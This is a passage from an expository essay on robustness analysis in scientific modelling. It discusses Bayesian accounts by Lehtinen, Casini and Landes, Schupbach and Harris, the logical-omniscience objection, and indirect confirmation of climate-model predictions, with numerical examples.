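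A mechanic uses similar reasoning when a car won't start. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the battery is flat and a 0.6 chance that something else is wrong. He fits another battery and the car still won't start. If a flat first battery would mean only a 0.1 chance that the replacement was flat too, the probability that the first was flat drops to about 0.06. If both batteries spent the winter on the same shelf, the chance of a flat replacement might be 0.5 instead, and the probability drops only to 0.25. The test is useless only if a flat first battery would guarantee a flat replacement.

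This supports Lehtinen's main claim, because the mechanic learns something even when the batteries' faults are related. But Lehtinen also holds that the second derivation reduces the probability that A₁ is responsible for R to zero, which goes too far. The second derivation proves that R can be derived without A₁, but A₁ may still have helped produce R in the first model, because A₂ might be doing the same job in the second, just as another battery might also be flat. So independence still affects how much the modeller learns.

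Lehtinen considers auxiliary assumptions that share a component, such as iceberg and linear transport costs, which both rise with distance. Agreement between models that use these assumptions gives more reason to believe the shared component as well as the core. This is harmless if the component is realistic, as it is here, but not if it is false.

High confidence in the robust theorem therefore requires every assumption in the family to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to R, a much stronger condition that Lehtinen calls absolute independence. He thinks it would be absurd to claim that robustness has no benefit unless this condition is met.

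### Shared assumptions in models of financial markets

Casini and Landes (2022) use Bayesian probability in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* to work out when agreement among models supports a hypothesis about the world. Their example comes from finance. In the standard theory, all traders have the same rational expectations, and outside shocks such as new technology move prices. This theory has trouble explaining why extreme daily price changes are so common and why turbulent periods cluster together. Two computer models reproduce these features with traders who differ from one another. In one, traders switch between strategies much as particles in a fluid change state, and in the other, trading rules evolve by a process that imitates natural selection. The hypothesis is that differences among traders are necessary for these features of real markets.

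Casini and Landes assume that if the hypothesis is true, each model's kind of trader is more likely to be compatible with the facts about real markets. A simulation is more likely to match market data if its traders are compatible with those facts, and also if its auxiliary assumptions resemble reality. None of these probabilities is 0 or 1. To keep the mathematics simple, they also treat the different kinds of trader as independent given the hypothesis, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

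Each matching model therefore supports the hypothesis. If the auxiliaries are independent too, a second match always adds support, and enough matches can bring the probability of the hypothesis arbitrarily close to 1, though this may take many models. As an illustration, Casini and Landes suppose that a match is only 1.2 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. It then takes eight models to raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.2 to above 0.5, and 24 to raise it to 0.95.

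They also show that modellers don't always have to vary the auxiliaries. The probability can approach 1 even if every model has the same ones, as long as a match is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, whether or not the auxiliaries resemble reality. Keeping the same auxiliaries can even support the hypothesis more than changing them, because each match also raises confidence in the auxiliaries, and a match is stronger evidence when the modeller trusts them.

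A simplified example shows when this happens. Suppose the auxiliaries have an even chance of being sound. If they are sound, a match has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. If they are unsound, the chance of a match is the same either way. Starting from 0.5, the probability of the hypothesis becomes:

| Chance of a match if auxiliaries are unsound | One match | Two matches, same auxiliaries | Two matches, different auxiliaries |
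|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The modeller gains by keeping the same auxiliaries if unsound ones rarely produce a match, because two matches are then a good sign that hers are sound. If unsound auxiliaries nearly always produce a match, she does better to change hers. If she keeps them and goes on adding models that match, the probability peaks at about 0.62 and then falls to 0.52 after 20 models, because such a long run of matches suggests that unsound auxiliaries are producing them.

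Odenbaugh and Alexandrova worry about this second case. Casini and Landes mostly exclude it by assuming that realistic auxiliaries make a match more likely than unrealistic ones do. They do discuss models designed specially to reproduce the data, and conclude that these provide almost no support. They also agree that if the probabilities are unjustified, the confirmation remains "empirically questionable". So they have shown that shared auxiliaries need not prevent confirmation. Whether shared auxiliaries prevent it in finance depends on probabilities that economists may disagree about, and Casini and Landes speculate that this disagreement is why the dispute over rational expectations persists.

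### Repeating a derivation

One might object that deriving a result again teaches us nothing new. A theorist who repeats the steps of a proof can at most find a mistake in her algebra, whereas repeating a measurement averages out random error.

The finding that keeping the same assumptions can be better seems to conflict with this, but the evidence in Casini and Landes's account is a match between a simulation and real market data. In one comparison, the modeller tests a single model against the first half of a series of observations and then the second. Unlike a repeated proof, the second test uses new observations. For the same reason, their results don't show that agreement among models could support the hypothesis without data.

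Robustness analysis differs from literal repetition because the modeller changes an assumption each time, but the objection still applies when the change is trivial. Lehtinen accepts that if a modeller was already almost sure that an auxiliary was irrelevant, replacing it will barely increase her confidence in the robust theorem. An economist who suspects that melting icebergs are behind Krugman's result could learn something from a model without them, but almost nothing from one with distances in miles instead of kilometres.

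## Ruling out rival explanations of the agreement

Replacing an assumption in a model is most informative when someone suspects that the assumption is producing the result. Schupbach builds a general account on this idea in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). He argues that detecting a result in a new way supports a hypothesis when the new detection rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones. The new method can closely resemble the old ones, as long as it differs in the respect relevant to the rival explanation.

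### Brown's moving particles

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed through a microscope that pollen grains in water kept moving. He checked that currents and evaporation weren't responsible. The grains came from *Clarkia pulchella*, whose pollen is unusually large and cylindrical, so he suspected that the movement was peculiar to that plant. But pollen of other shapes moved too. To test whether something alive in the pollen, such as a sexual drive, was moving the grains, Brown tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx. He saw the same movement in every mineral that he could grind finely enough to suspend in water.

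Over the following decades, physicists changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way they suspended the particles, but the movement continued. It did depend on the size of the particles and the temperature of the liquid. In 1905 Einstein attributed it to molecules in the liquid striking the particles. Perrin later reviewed the experiments and concluded that the cause had to be movement within the liquid itself.

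Brown's tests on one kind of pollen and on many kinds were far from independent. They had almost everything in common, so a flaw in the set-up could have spoiled both. Schupbach argues that the second test was still an advance because it ruled out an explanation that the first had left open. It would have been much less useful to somebody who had never thought the kind of plant mattered.

### Five conditions

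Let R be the result, here the movement, and let Rₖ mean that scientists have detected R with method k, either by observing it or by deriving it from a model. H is the hypothesis the scientists hope to support, and H′ is a rival.

Schupbach measures how well a hypothesis h explains some evidence e by comparing the probability of h if e is true with its probability if e is false. He developed the measure with Jan Sprenger:

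ε(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

The score is 1 if h guarantees e, 0 if h makes no difference to e, and −1 if h guarantees that e is false. If h has a probability of 0.6 when e is true and 0.2 when e is false, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. For someone who already accepts a further claim p, the score becomes ε(e, h | p), and every probability in the formula is also conditional on p.

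The measure uses only probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish an explanation from a mere sign. A falling barometer would score well as an explanation of a storm. So before applying the measure, scientists have to choose hypotheses that would actually explain the evidence.

A new detection supports H, on Schupbach's account, when five conditions hold:

1. Past detections: scientists have already detected R with n − 1 methods. In symbols, they know E, where E = R₁ & R₂ & … & Rₙ₋₁.
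2. Success: H and H′ each explain those detections to some degree. In symbols, ε(E, H) > 0 and ε(E, H′) > 0.
3. Competition: H and H′ can't both be true, or H does nothing more to explain E once somebody accepts H′. In symbols, P(H & H′) = 0 or ε(E, H | H′) ≤ 0.
4. Discrimination: given the past detections, H would strongly explain detecting R with the next method, and H′ would strongly explain failing to detect it. In symbols, ε(Rₙ, H | E) ≈ 1 and ε(not-Rₙ, H′ | E) ≈ 1.
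5. New detection: the next method does detect R. In symbols, scientists learn Rₙ.

In Brown's case, E is the movement of the pollen, H is the hypothesis that movement within the liquid causes it, and H′ is the hypothesis that something alive in the grains causes it. The next method is to use a mineral powder instead of pollen. Both causes could be at work, but anyone who already thinks that living grains move themselves doesn't need the liquid to explain the movement. If both causes were at work, the powder would also move, so H′ gives a strong reason to expect a motionless powder only if it means that life is the sole cause.

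Suppose that after seeing the pollen move, a scientist gives H a probability of 0.2 and H′ a probability of 0.5. The other 0.3 goes to all the remaining explanations, such as an effect of the lighting. She thinks the powder has a 0.99 chance of moving if H is true, a 0.01 chance if H′ is true and an even chance otherwise. The two scores in the discrimination condition are then 0.99 and 0.96. When the powder moves, the probability of H becomes:

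0.198 / (0.198 + 0.005 + 0.15) = 0.56

H′ falls to 0.01. The remaining explanations also gain, from 0.3 to 0.42, because the experiment did less damage to them than to H′.

Schupbach proves that H always becomes more probable if the two hypotheses exclude each other. The size of the increase depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier detections. His proof implies that the new probability of H is at least about P(H | E) / [1 − P(H′ | E)]. Here that minimum is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If H′ had started with a probability of only 0.05, the minimum would have been 0.21, so eliminating a rival that hardly anybody believed may raise the probability of H very little.

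### From powders to climate models

Schupbach applies the same account to models. In the predator-prey case, H is the Volterra principle and the claim that the model accurately represents real predators and prey. A critic might suspect that the model yields the principle because it assumes that prey cannot hide. A second model that lets prey hide and still yields the principle eliminates that rival explanation.

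This works only for rivals that some available model can eliminate. Every differential equation in the family allows fractions of an animal, so comparing the equations can't rule out the hypothesis that this undischarged idealization produces the result. Suppose, keeping the numbers from Brown's case, that this hypothesis has the remaining probability of 0.3. Agreement among the equations is as likely under it as under H. Eliminating H′ then raises the probability of H from 0.2 to about 0.4 and that of the idealization hypothesis from 0.3 to about 0.6, so H is still the less probable of the two.

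In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, Winsberg extends the account to climate research, where he thinks both simulations and real-world data can rule out alternative explanations. His 2018 book *Philosophy and Climate Science* gives a simple example involving equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Suppose a simulation gives a figure above 2 °C. The real figure may be above 2 °C, or the result may be an artefact of the simulation's coarse grid, which divides the atmosphere into boxes. Modellers can halve the size of the boxes, then halve it again. If the result stays the same, the grid becomes a much less likely explanation.

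Clouds are another possible source of error. They are too small for a grid whose boxes are typically 50 to 100 kilometres across, so modellers use schemes that estimate their effects from larger-scale quantities. Winsberg suggests replacing one cloud scheme with another and checking whether the result still holds. He admits that deciding when modellers have tried enough schemes takes subtle judgement. Harris considers clouds the more relevant example, since a finer grid often requires more computing power than climate scientists have.

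Harris also discusses the philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin's objection that real climate models differ in many ways at once. If only the cloud scheme changes, a critic who blames the old scheme for the result should expect the result to disappear. If the ocean and the ice change too, she has less reason to expect this, because one of the new parts might produce the result by itself. The natural remedy is to change one part at a time. In a 2020 paper whose abstract is on PhilArchive, Chris Smeenk and Sarah Gallagher recommend something similar for simulations of the universe. They think agreement among diverse simulations isn't enough, and propose structured tests of the code that isolate possible sources of error.

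### What would explain the models' agreement

Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brown's experiments. But she argues that it can't apply to any case, including Winsberg's cloud schemes, in which scientists use models with incompatible assumptions about a system to find out whether R is true of that system.

Molecules that strike a grain make it move, so H explains what Brown saw. Suppose instead that two models of an epidemic both imply that an intervention will eradicate the disease. Even if the intervention will work, this fact alone doesn't explain why the models imply it, since modellers can run them before anybody intervenes. Harris therefore thinks that H must combine two claims, that the intervention will eradicate the disease and that both models are adequate for finding out whether it will. A model is adequate if it yields R when R is true and not otherwise.

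The models must also be adequate for a reason. Harris imagines a model that wrongly assumes the liver, rather than the kidneys, breaks down a drug, but still gives the right concentration in the blood. She counts this as luck unless someone has reason to think that the organ doesn't matter. If the models were adequate only by luck, H would be an arbitrary pairing of two claims, and evidence for one would not support the other.

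Schupbach can accept this addition because he had already attached a claim about accuracy to his own H. The difficulty comes when Harris asks what a scientist could believe about two incompatible models. For the cloud schemes, the obvious rival explanation is that the result depends on the first scheme and will disappear without it. Harris then presents a dilemma.

A scientist may believe that at most one of the schemes can be adequate except by luck, because they are competing descriptions of the same clouds. H then has a probability of zero, because it requires both simulations to be adequate. Or she may believe that the difference between the schemes is irrelevant, so that the simulations are either both adequate or both inadequate. H is then possible, but she would expect the second simulation to give the same result as the first under H and under every rival she takes seriously, so the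 discrimination condition fails.

### Two rooms of witnesses

Harris illustrates the dilemma with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and anyone else can only guess or lie. The first two people the investigator questions both name suspect 1. She knows that at most one of them saw the murder, so she can't explain their agreement by supposing that both did.

In Room B, either everybody saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. After hearing one person, the investigator learns nothing from the rest. Schupbach's account doesn't apply here either, but Harris doesn't count this as a flaw, since the agreement provides no evidence.

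Room A is more of a problem for Schupbach, because agreement there can be good evidence. Suppose the investigator knows that exactly one of five people in the room is a witness, and that the other four will each name one of four suspects at random. The suspects are equally likely to be guilty, so the probability that suspect 1 is guilty starts at 0.25. It rises by 0.15 with each person who names suspect 1, and reaches 1 if all five do, because one of them must be the witness. Harris calls this agreement a "happy" coincidence. It raises the investigator's confidence, though she has no single explanation for it.

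Her example works like Orzack and Sober's example of the doctor who knew that one of two diagnoses was right, because it relies on knowing that a witness is in the room. If there were an even chance that nobody in the room saw the murder, five matching answers would raise the probability only to 0.625. Harris recognizes that the same difficulty applies to models. To argue that a larger collection is more likely to contain an adequate model, scientists need some idea of what an adequate model could look like and how well their collection covers the possibilities.

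### Not knowing which room

Many climate scientists don't know whether the difference between two cloud schemes matters. Harris compares them with an investigator who doesn't know which room she is in. She has no suitable H if she is in Room A, and no suitable H′ if she is in Room B. Harris concludes that an investigator who is unsure can't have both a suitable H and a suitable H′.

This doesn't follow. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. Somebody who knows which it is learns nothing from tossing it, but one toss settles the question for somebody who doesn't know. A scientist who is unsure about the cloud schemes is in a similar position. Before running the second simulation, she might divide her confidence among three possibilities:

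- H: the schemes' differences don't matter, both simulations are adequate, and climate sensitivity is above 2 °C. She gives this 0.4.
- H′: the result depends on the first scheme, and the second simulation won't yield it. She gives this 0.4 as well.
- A shared flaw: the schemes' differences don't matter, but both simulations are inadequate for some other reason. She gives this the remaining 0.2.

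H and H′ both have positive probabilities, and they predict opposite outcomes for the second simulation. If it yields the same result as the first, H′ is eliminated and the probability of H rises to 0.67. If she also thinks that a sensitivity above 2 °C has an even chance when H is false, the probability of such a sensitivity rises from 0.7 to 0.83. Schupbach's account therefore seems to apply to Winsberg's example.

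The defence is limited because Harris grants Schupbach that whatever supports H also supports the claim that R is true of the world, which isn't always so. If the scientist thinks the first cloud scheme is the good one, R could well be true even if only that scheme yields it. Suppose she gives R a 0.9 chance if H′ is true, and starts with 0.2 for H, 0.4 for H′ and 0.4 for a shared flaw. When the second simulation agrees, H rises from 0.2 to 0.33, but the probability of R falls from 0.76 to 0.67 because a flaw in both simulations is now more likely. A defender of Schupbach therefore has to show that R was less likely under the eliminated rival than under the explanations that remain.

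A defender can also cite Dethier's point that models based on Newton's and Einstein's incompatible theories can both be accurate about most planets. Harris can reply that an astronomer who knows this expects the models to agree and learns nothing when they do. But somebody had to do the calculations first, and until then an astronomer could reasonably have doubted that the differences were small enough to ignore.

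### How certain the next detection must be

Lehtinen raises a separate problem with the discrimination condition, which requires the next detection to be almost certain if H is true. He argues that a modeller could be this confident only if she already expected the changed assumption to be irrelevant. She would then learn almost nothing from showing that it is irrelevant, and Schupbach's proof would cover only trivial cases.

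Schupbach can answer that the detection has to be almost certain given H, and the modeller may doubt H. In the example from Brown, the powder had a 0.99 chance of moving if H was true but only a 0.35 chance overall, so the scientist did not expect it to move and learned a good deal when it did. But when a modeller is sure that a change is irrelevant, H′ already has almost no probability, so ruling it out yields a negligible gain by Schupbach's own formula.

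Lehtinen's point is stronger if H is only the claim that the core helps to produce R. A modeller might accept this about predators and prey and still wonder whether the Volterra principle also requires that prey cannot hide. Even given H, she would then be unsure whether a model with hiding places would yield the principle. H makes the next detection almost certain only if it is the claim that the core produces R without that assumption. This claim is bolder, and she may have less reason to believe it at the start.

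Schupbach could also relax the condition, and Lehtinen concedes that the proof might then work. If the powder's chance of moving had been 0.8 under H and 0.3 under H′, the probability of H would still have risen from 0.2 to 0.35. But the probability of H′ would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.33, so Brown would have needed several more experiments of this kind to rule out H′.

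## Whether learning what a model entails can be evidence

On Schupbach's account, a scientist can be unsure whether the next method will detect R. That makes sense for Brown's powders, since nobody could have calculated in advance whether a ground-up piece of the Sphinx would move in water. But logic and mathematics already determine whether a model yields R before anyone does the derivation. In *The epistemic status of derivational robustness* (2025), Orzack and Sober, joined by Brian McLoone, base a new version of their 1993 objection on this difference.

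### Updating on a logical truth

Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. "Either it is raining or it isn't" has this probability whatever the weather, and so does a statement that certain equations imply a certain result, if they do imply it. Let T be the statement that a model entails R, and let H be any hypothesis about the world. Since T is true in every possible situation, its probability is 1 whether or not H is true. Bayes' theorem then gives:

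P(H | T) = P(H) × P(T | H) / P(T) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

So learning T does not change the probability of H. Learning that ten more models entail R does not change it either, because this only adds ten more logical truths. According to Lehtinen, McLoone, Orzack and Sober conclude that scientists update on tautologies under the existing accounts, which therefore fail to show what anyone gains from robustness.

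Schupbach's account of models is one target of this objection. He needs a rival hypothesis under which the next model would probably fail to yield R. If the model does entail R, the probability of failure is zero under every hypothesis, so deriving R from it can't favor one hypothesis over another. Lehtinen says that every explanatory score would then equal 1. But under Schupbach's formula the score is undefined, because the formula includes the probability of a hypothesis given an event with probability zero.

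The argument also applies to the earlier calculation in which a model had a 0.8 chance of yielding R if R was true and a 0.3 chance if it was false. Both chances should have been 1, or both 0. The argument applies to Casini and Landes too, although their evidence is a match between a simulation and market data. Economists knew about extreme price changes before they built these simulations, and once the data are known, whether a program reproduces them depends only on what the program computes.

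The argument does not apply to measurements, because no logical truth determines what a thermometer will read. It also does not apply to most of Weisberg's account, because he denied that comparing models confirms a robust theorem.

### Logical omniscience

The calculation is correct for someone who is logically omniscient, meaning that she already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that rational people are like this. A logically omniscient Volterra would have known at once which of his results still hold when there is a limit on the prey, so he would not have needed a second model.

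Real people don't always see what follows from what they know. In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a weak chess player who makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. He knew the rules and could see the board, but he didn't work out what would follow from the move. Some apparent ignorance of logical truths is really ignorance of words, as when someone can't say whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces because they don't know what "dodecahedron" means. The chess player's mistake isn't of this kind, and neither is an ecologist's uncertainty about what her equations imply.

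Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even an ideally rational person need not be logically omniscient, because certainty about logic can conflict with the duty to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. For example, a mathematician might correctly prove a theorem and then learn that someone has slipped her a drug that makes people accept bad proofs. She would then have good reason to doubt the theorem, although it is a logical truth. If Skipper is right, one cannot dismiss a lack of omniscience as simply a failure to meet an ideal of rationality.

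It is harder to say what should replace the ideal. Some philosophers let people give positive probability to impossible situations. Schwarz asks which situation the chess player could have had in mind, since neither one where the bishop couldn't move nor one where its move was no threat seems right. Other philosophers suppose that people store information in separate fragments, but Schwarz points out that a player may combine two or three facts easily and fail with seven or eight. He doubts that there has to be a simple general theory of such failures.

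### Mercury's orbit

Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) is the best-known attempt to let Bayesians learn logical facts. The standard example is Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, which slowly moves around the sun. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that the pull of the other planets left about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1915 Einstein derived the missing amount from general relativity, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

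A standard Bayesian has trouble explaining why. Astronomers had known about the movement for decades, so its probability was already 1. The derivation established a logical truth, which also had probability 1, so neither could raise the probability of anything.

Garber proposed treating "the theory entails the observation" as a simple sentence, whose internal structure plays no role in the rules of probability. A physicist can then give it a probability between 0 and 1, as she would for "it will rain tomorrow". To connect the sentence with its meaning, Garber required that anyone certain of both the theory and the entailment also be certain of the observation. He showed that such probabilities can be consistent, and that learning the entailment can therefore raise the theory's probability.

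For example, suppose a physicist gives general relativity a probability of 0.1 before the derivation. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the theory will yield the missing 43 arcseconds if it is true, and a 0.05 chance if it is false, since a false theory would have to get there by luck. When Einstein's derivation succeeds, the probability of the theory becomes:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 0.67

This is a large gain from pure calculation, but it depends on the observation. The physicist expects a true theory to yield 43 arcseconds only because astronomers have measured that amount. If nobody had measured it, the derivation would have given her a prediction to test but no reason to be more confident in the theory. Modellers who use robustness analysis are often in that position, because they haven't observed R.

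### Two rules for learning from derivations

Lehtinen's reply is in the same spirit as Garber's. He notes that McLoone, Orzack and Sober's argument depends on omniscience and that they explicitly invite non-standard approaches to probability. He proposes two rules for modellers who don't yet know what their assumptions imply:

1. The Derivational Confirmation Rule: if a modeller derives R from a combination of assumptions that includes X, and nobody has derived R from that combination before, the probability of R given X goes up.
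2. The Derivational Disconfirmation Rule: if a modeller derives R from a combination that doesn't include X, the probability of R given X goes down, or the probability that R needs X becomes zero.

Lehtinen reads "the probability of R given X" mainly as the modeller's estimate of how likely it is that X is necessary for deriving R. This estimate makes sense even if X is false. The usual definition, the probability that R and X are both true divided by the probability of X, gives zero divided by zero when X is an assumption that everyone knows to be false.

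His own example is the Volterra principle. The first model adds three auxiliary assumptions to the core: prey can't take cover, the predators' growth doesn't depend on how crowded they are, and the poison kills both species in proportion to their numbers. In a second model, prey can take cover and the other assumptions stay the same.

Suppose that in such a model five prey are always hidden, so the predators can find only x − 5 of them. With the constants used before, the number of predators holds steady when they can find 25 prey, which means 30 in total. Those 30 prey support 12 predators. After the poison, the predators need to find 35 prey, so the total rises to 40 while the number of predators falls to about 9.1, and the principle still holds.

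When Volterra derived the principle from the first model, the first rule raised the probability that R needs the core and each of the three auxiliaries, since each was part of a new combination. The second derivation raises this probability again for everything the two models share. But R has now been derived without the assumption that prey can't take cover, so by the second rule, the probability that R needs that assumption falls to zero.

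Lehtinen's rules give only the direction of each change. We can add numbers by supposing that exactly one assumption is responsible for R, and setting aside the one about the poison:

| Assumption that may be responsible for R | After the first model | After the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey affect each other (core) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Prey can't take cover | 0.30 | 0 |
| Crowding doesn't affect predators' growth | 0.20 | 0.29 |

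The second derivation reduces the 0.30 to zero, and the other two assumptions gain that probability in proportion to what they already had. In a case this simple, the rules amount to ordinary Bayesian updating, except that the modeller was unsure about a logical fact.

The table also shows their main weakness, which is that the second rule lowers an assumption's standing only if someone has derived R without it. Both models assume that crowding doesn't affect predators, so the rule doesn't lower the standing of this idealization, which rises by the same proportion as the core's. Lehtinen accepts this but says the increase doesn't show that R needs the assumption. Later work has found the principle somewhat robust to changing that assumption.

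### When the rules apply

The first of two preconditions Lehtinen adds is that the modeller must not already know that one of the assumptions entails R by itself. If she knew that the core did, she would have a general proof and nothing left to learn from a second model. Modellers usually meet this precondition in practice.

The second precondition is that the new derivation must show that R does not need at least one auxiliary the modeller had thought it might need. In the table, she gave the assumption about cover a probability of 0.30. If she had given it only 0.01, eliminating it would have raised the probability of a core from 0.50 to just 0.505. The gain is larger when the modeller starts with serious doubts about several auxiliaries and removes them, and it shrinks as the theorem becomes better established. Lehtinen mentions Einstein's derivation as an exceptional case in which a single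 success made a dramatic difference.

The second rule reduces a probability to zero only for assumptions that modellers have used to derive R in the family of models they are studying, and it is weaker for causes outside that family. The economist Thomas Schelling showed with a checkerboard that neighbourhoods can become sharply segregated even if residents have only a mild preference for neighbours of their own race. His model didn't include institutional racism in city planning, which could also produce segregation. A real city may have had both causes. Lehtinen says that the derivation lowers the probability of segregation given racist planning, but doesn't rule out planning as a cause.

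### The moon and the green cheese

A reviewer of Lehtinen's paper pointed out an apparent absurdity. If a model entails R, it still entails R after someone adds the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese, because extra premises can't invalidate a deduction. The enlarged model is a new combination of assumptions, so by the first rule, deriving R from it should make the assumption about the moon look relevant to predators and prey.

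The second rule prevents this. Modellers have already derived R from the original model, which contains no assumption about cheese, so the probability that R depends on such an assumption is zero.

That answer works only if the second rule is justified. Lehtinen justifies it in the paper's appendix with a condition that the philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposed in 2014. When evidence supports a conjunction of claims, Schurz allows the support to spread to one of them only if dropping that claim would make the evidence less probable. The original predator-prey model makes R as probable as the enlarged one does, so the claim about cheese gets no support.

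This removes the absurdity for any addition that someone has tried leaving out. It protects less against an irrelevant assumption that has been in every model from the start. For such assumptions, Lehtinen relies on the modeller's background knowledge. Nobody needs a derivation to know that the moon has no effect on sharks, but they may well need one to find out whether it matters that the equations allow fractions of a shark.

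### What the reply concedes

Applied to real scientists, the 2025 argument would wrongly imply that the shopkeeper who adds up her receipts learns nothing about how much money should be in the till. McLoone, Orzack and Sober are right that standard probability theory can't represent what she learns. That is a serious problem for anyone who offers a standard Bayesian proof that agreement among models confirms empirical claims, but it doesn't show that derivations are useless.

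Lehtinen's rules have their own problem, because an assumption can be necessary for a result without making it likely. Fire needs oxygen, for example, but most rooms that contain oxygen are not on fire. According to the robust theorem, R follows from the core, other things equal, so to use the theorem a modeller has to know how likely R is in a lake where predators and prey affect each other. Lehtinen uses the same notation for this probability and for the probability that the core is necessary, although he says that the second only helps to determine the first.

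In the predator-prey case, the core can be necessary for the principle without being sufficient. If neither species affects the other and the habitat holds 100 prey, the same poison reduces the prey from 100 to 80, so the other assumptions don't yield the principle without the core. But Räz showed that the principle can fail even with the core, if prey breed faster when there are more of them. Showing that an auxiliary is unnecessary reduces what the theorem requires, which is a better reason to expect R in a real lake than the core's being necessary.

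Lehtinen accepts much of the 1993 argument. He agrees that deriving R from more models doesn't change how well any direct observation fits R, so such observations support R no more than before. He also accepts that the gain from his rules is non-empirical until scientists bring in evidence about the world. Orzack and Sober had used nearly the same word as a criticism, but Lehtinen holds that a non-empirical gain is still a gain.

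That seems right, but derivations can at best bring a modeller to the beliefs that an omniscient person would hold given the same observations. The earlier biologist gave the core a probability of only 0.1, and R a probability of 0.3 if the core is false. Even if her derivations convinced her that the core guarantees R, her probability for R would rise only to 0.37.

Lehtinen thinks that existing observations, not only new ones, can help more than modellers realize when they support other results that depend on the same core assumptions. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (McLoone 2023) argues that evidence for one consequence of a theory does not always support another, but can when the theory and its consequences stand in the right probabilistic relations.

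## How evidence for one model result can support another: climate models

Old lava can be evidence about ancient climates. Lava aligns with the earth's magnetic field as it cools, and in the 1950s scientists found that lava on the ocean floor pointed in different directions depending on when it had erupted. The theory of continental drift can explain this, and it also implies that the climate of any given place has changed over time, because continents move. The lava supports the claim about climate by supporting the theory, even though that claim implies nothing about lava. *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation* (Lehtinen 2017) takes this example of indirect confirmation from the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin.

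Evidence for one part of a theory doesn't always support the rest. Suppose someone's theory is that it rained in Paris last night and that a certain coin will land heads. Wet streets in Paris support the theory as a whole but are no evidence about the coin. McLoone therefore requires the right probabilistic relations, like those between two effects of a common cause. His main historical example is Kepler, who used data about Mars's elliptical orbit to justify a claim about the earth's. In *On coherent sets and the transmission of confirmation*, Dietrich and Moretti (2005) prove that evidence for one hypothesis also supports another if the two are sufficiently coherent by certain probabilistic measures.

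### From past warming to future warming

Climate models yield some results that scientists can check and others that they can't. The models reproduce the warming of the past century, which thermometers have recorded, and they predict more warming, which nobody has observed yet. Their shared core is the effect of added greenhouse gases. Sunlight passes through these gases and heats the ground, which sends the energy back at longer wavelengths that the gases absorb. The auxiliary assumptions include rules for estimating the effects of clouds, vegetation and turbulence. Lehtinen argues that the thermometer readings can support the prediction by this route:

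temperature records → past warming → shared core → future warming

The arrows show the direction in which support travels. Robustness matters because a model has many parts besides the core, and the two kinds of warming might depend on different ones. Suppose two models share the core and a scheme for ocean mixing but have different cloud schemes. Lehtinen's argument then has four steps:

1. The first model reproduces past warming. The temperature records give some support to its core, its ocean scheme and its cloud scheme, since the modellers don't know which of these the result needs.
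2. The second model also reproduces past warming. The result therefore doesn't need either particular cloud scheme, and the support goes to the core and the ocean scheme.
3. The second model predicts future warming. This prediction might come from its cloud scheme, which the temperature records no longer support.
4. The first model predicts future warming too. Both results now seem to depend on the core and the ocean scheme, so the temperature records can support the prediction.

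Both results have to be robust. After the third step, past warming is robust but future warming isn't, so the prediction may not depend on the parts that the records support. If instead both models predicted future warming but only the first had reproduced past warming, that success might be due to its cloud scheme, and the records would then support that scheme rather than the core.

Robustness can increase how much temperature records support a prediction of future warming. Suppose a scientist gives the core a probability of 0.5. She thinks past warming has a probability of 0.9 if the core is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so the records raise her probability for the core to 0.75. If she suspects that the prediction of future warming comes from a cloud scheme, she might give future warming a probability of only 0.6 if the core is right, and 0.3 if it is wrong. The records then raise her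 probability for future warming from 0.45 to 0.525. If further derivations persuade her to replace the 0.6 with 0.9, the same records raise it from 0.60 to 0.75, which is twice the increase.

Lehtinen acknowledges that if the two cloud schemes share a component that nobody has noticed, the modellers may give the core too much credit.

### The part of the model that everyone knows is false

In the example, some of the support goes to the ocean scheme, which both models use. Such schemes are usually false if taken literally. McLoone objects that a component known to be false has a probability of zero, and so does any combination that includes it. Since evidence can't raise a probability of zero, such a combination can't gain support from past warming or pass any on to future warming.

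Lehtinen replies that this standard would prevent evidence from ever confirming a model, since every model contains idealizations. He also thinks modellers may have good reason to believe that a result doesn't depend on the ocean scheme before anyone has derived it without the scheme. He cares about how likely it is that the results depend on the scheme, and cares little about how far the scheme is from the truth. He presents this only as a preliminary outline.

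The reply seems workable, but it changes what the evidence supports. The temperature records can support the core together with the claim that the ocean scheme's errors make no difference to either result, because that claim can have a positive probability. They can't support the claim that the core and the scheme are both true. The scheme is an undischarged idealization, and to find out whether its errors are harmless, modellers would have to try another ocean scheme or compare this one with measurements of how the ocean takes up heat.

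### Lloyd's evidence for the parts and the whole

Lehtinen developed his account partly to make an earlier argument by Lloyd more precise. Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, proposed a robust theorem for these models: other things equal, if greenhouse gases interact in a lawlike way with the earth's energy budget, the global mean temperature will rise. Her later account of "model robustness" combines evidence for the core, the auxiliaries and the results.

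The evidence for the core goes back to the mid-nineteenth century, when John Tyndall connected carbon dioxide and other gases with warming in laboratory experiments. A laboratory isn't much like the whole atmosphere, so scientists also needed evidence on a larger scale.

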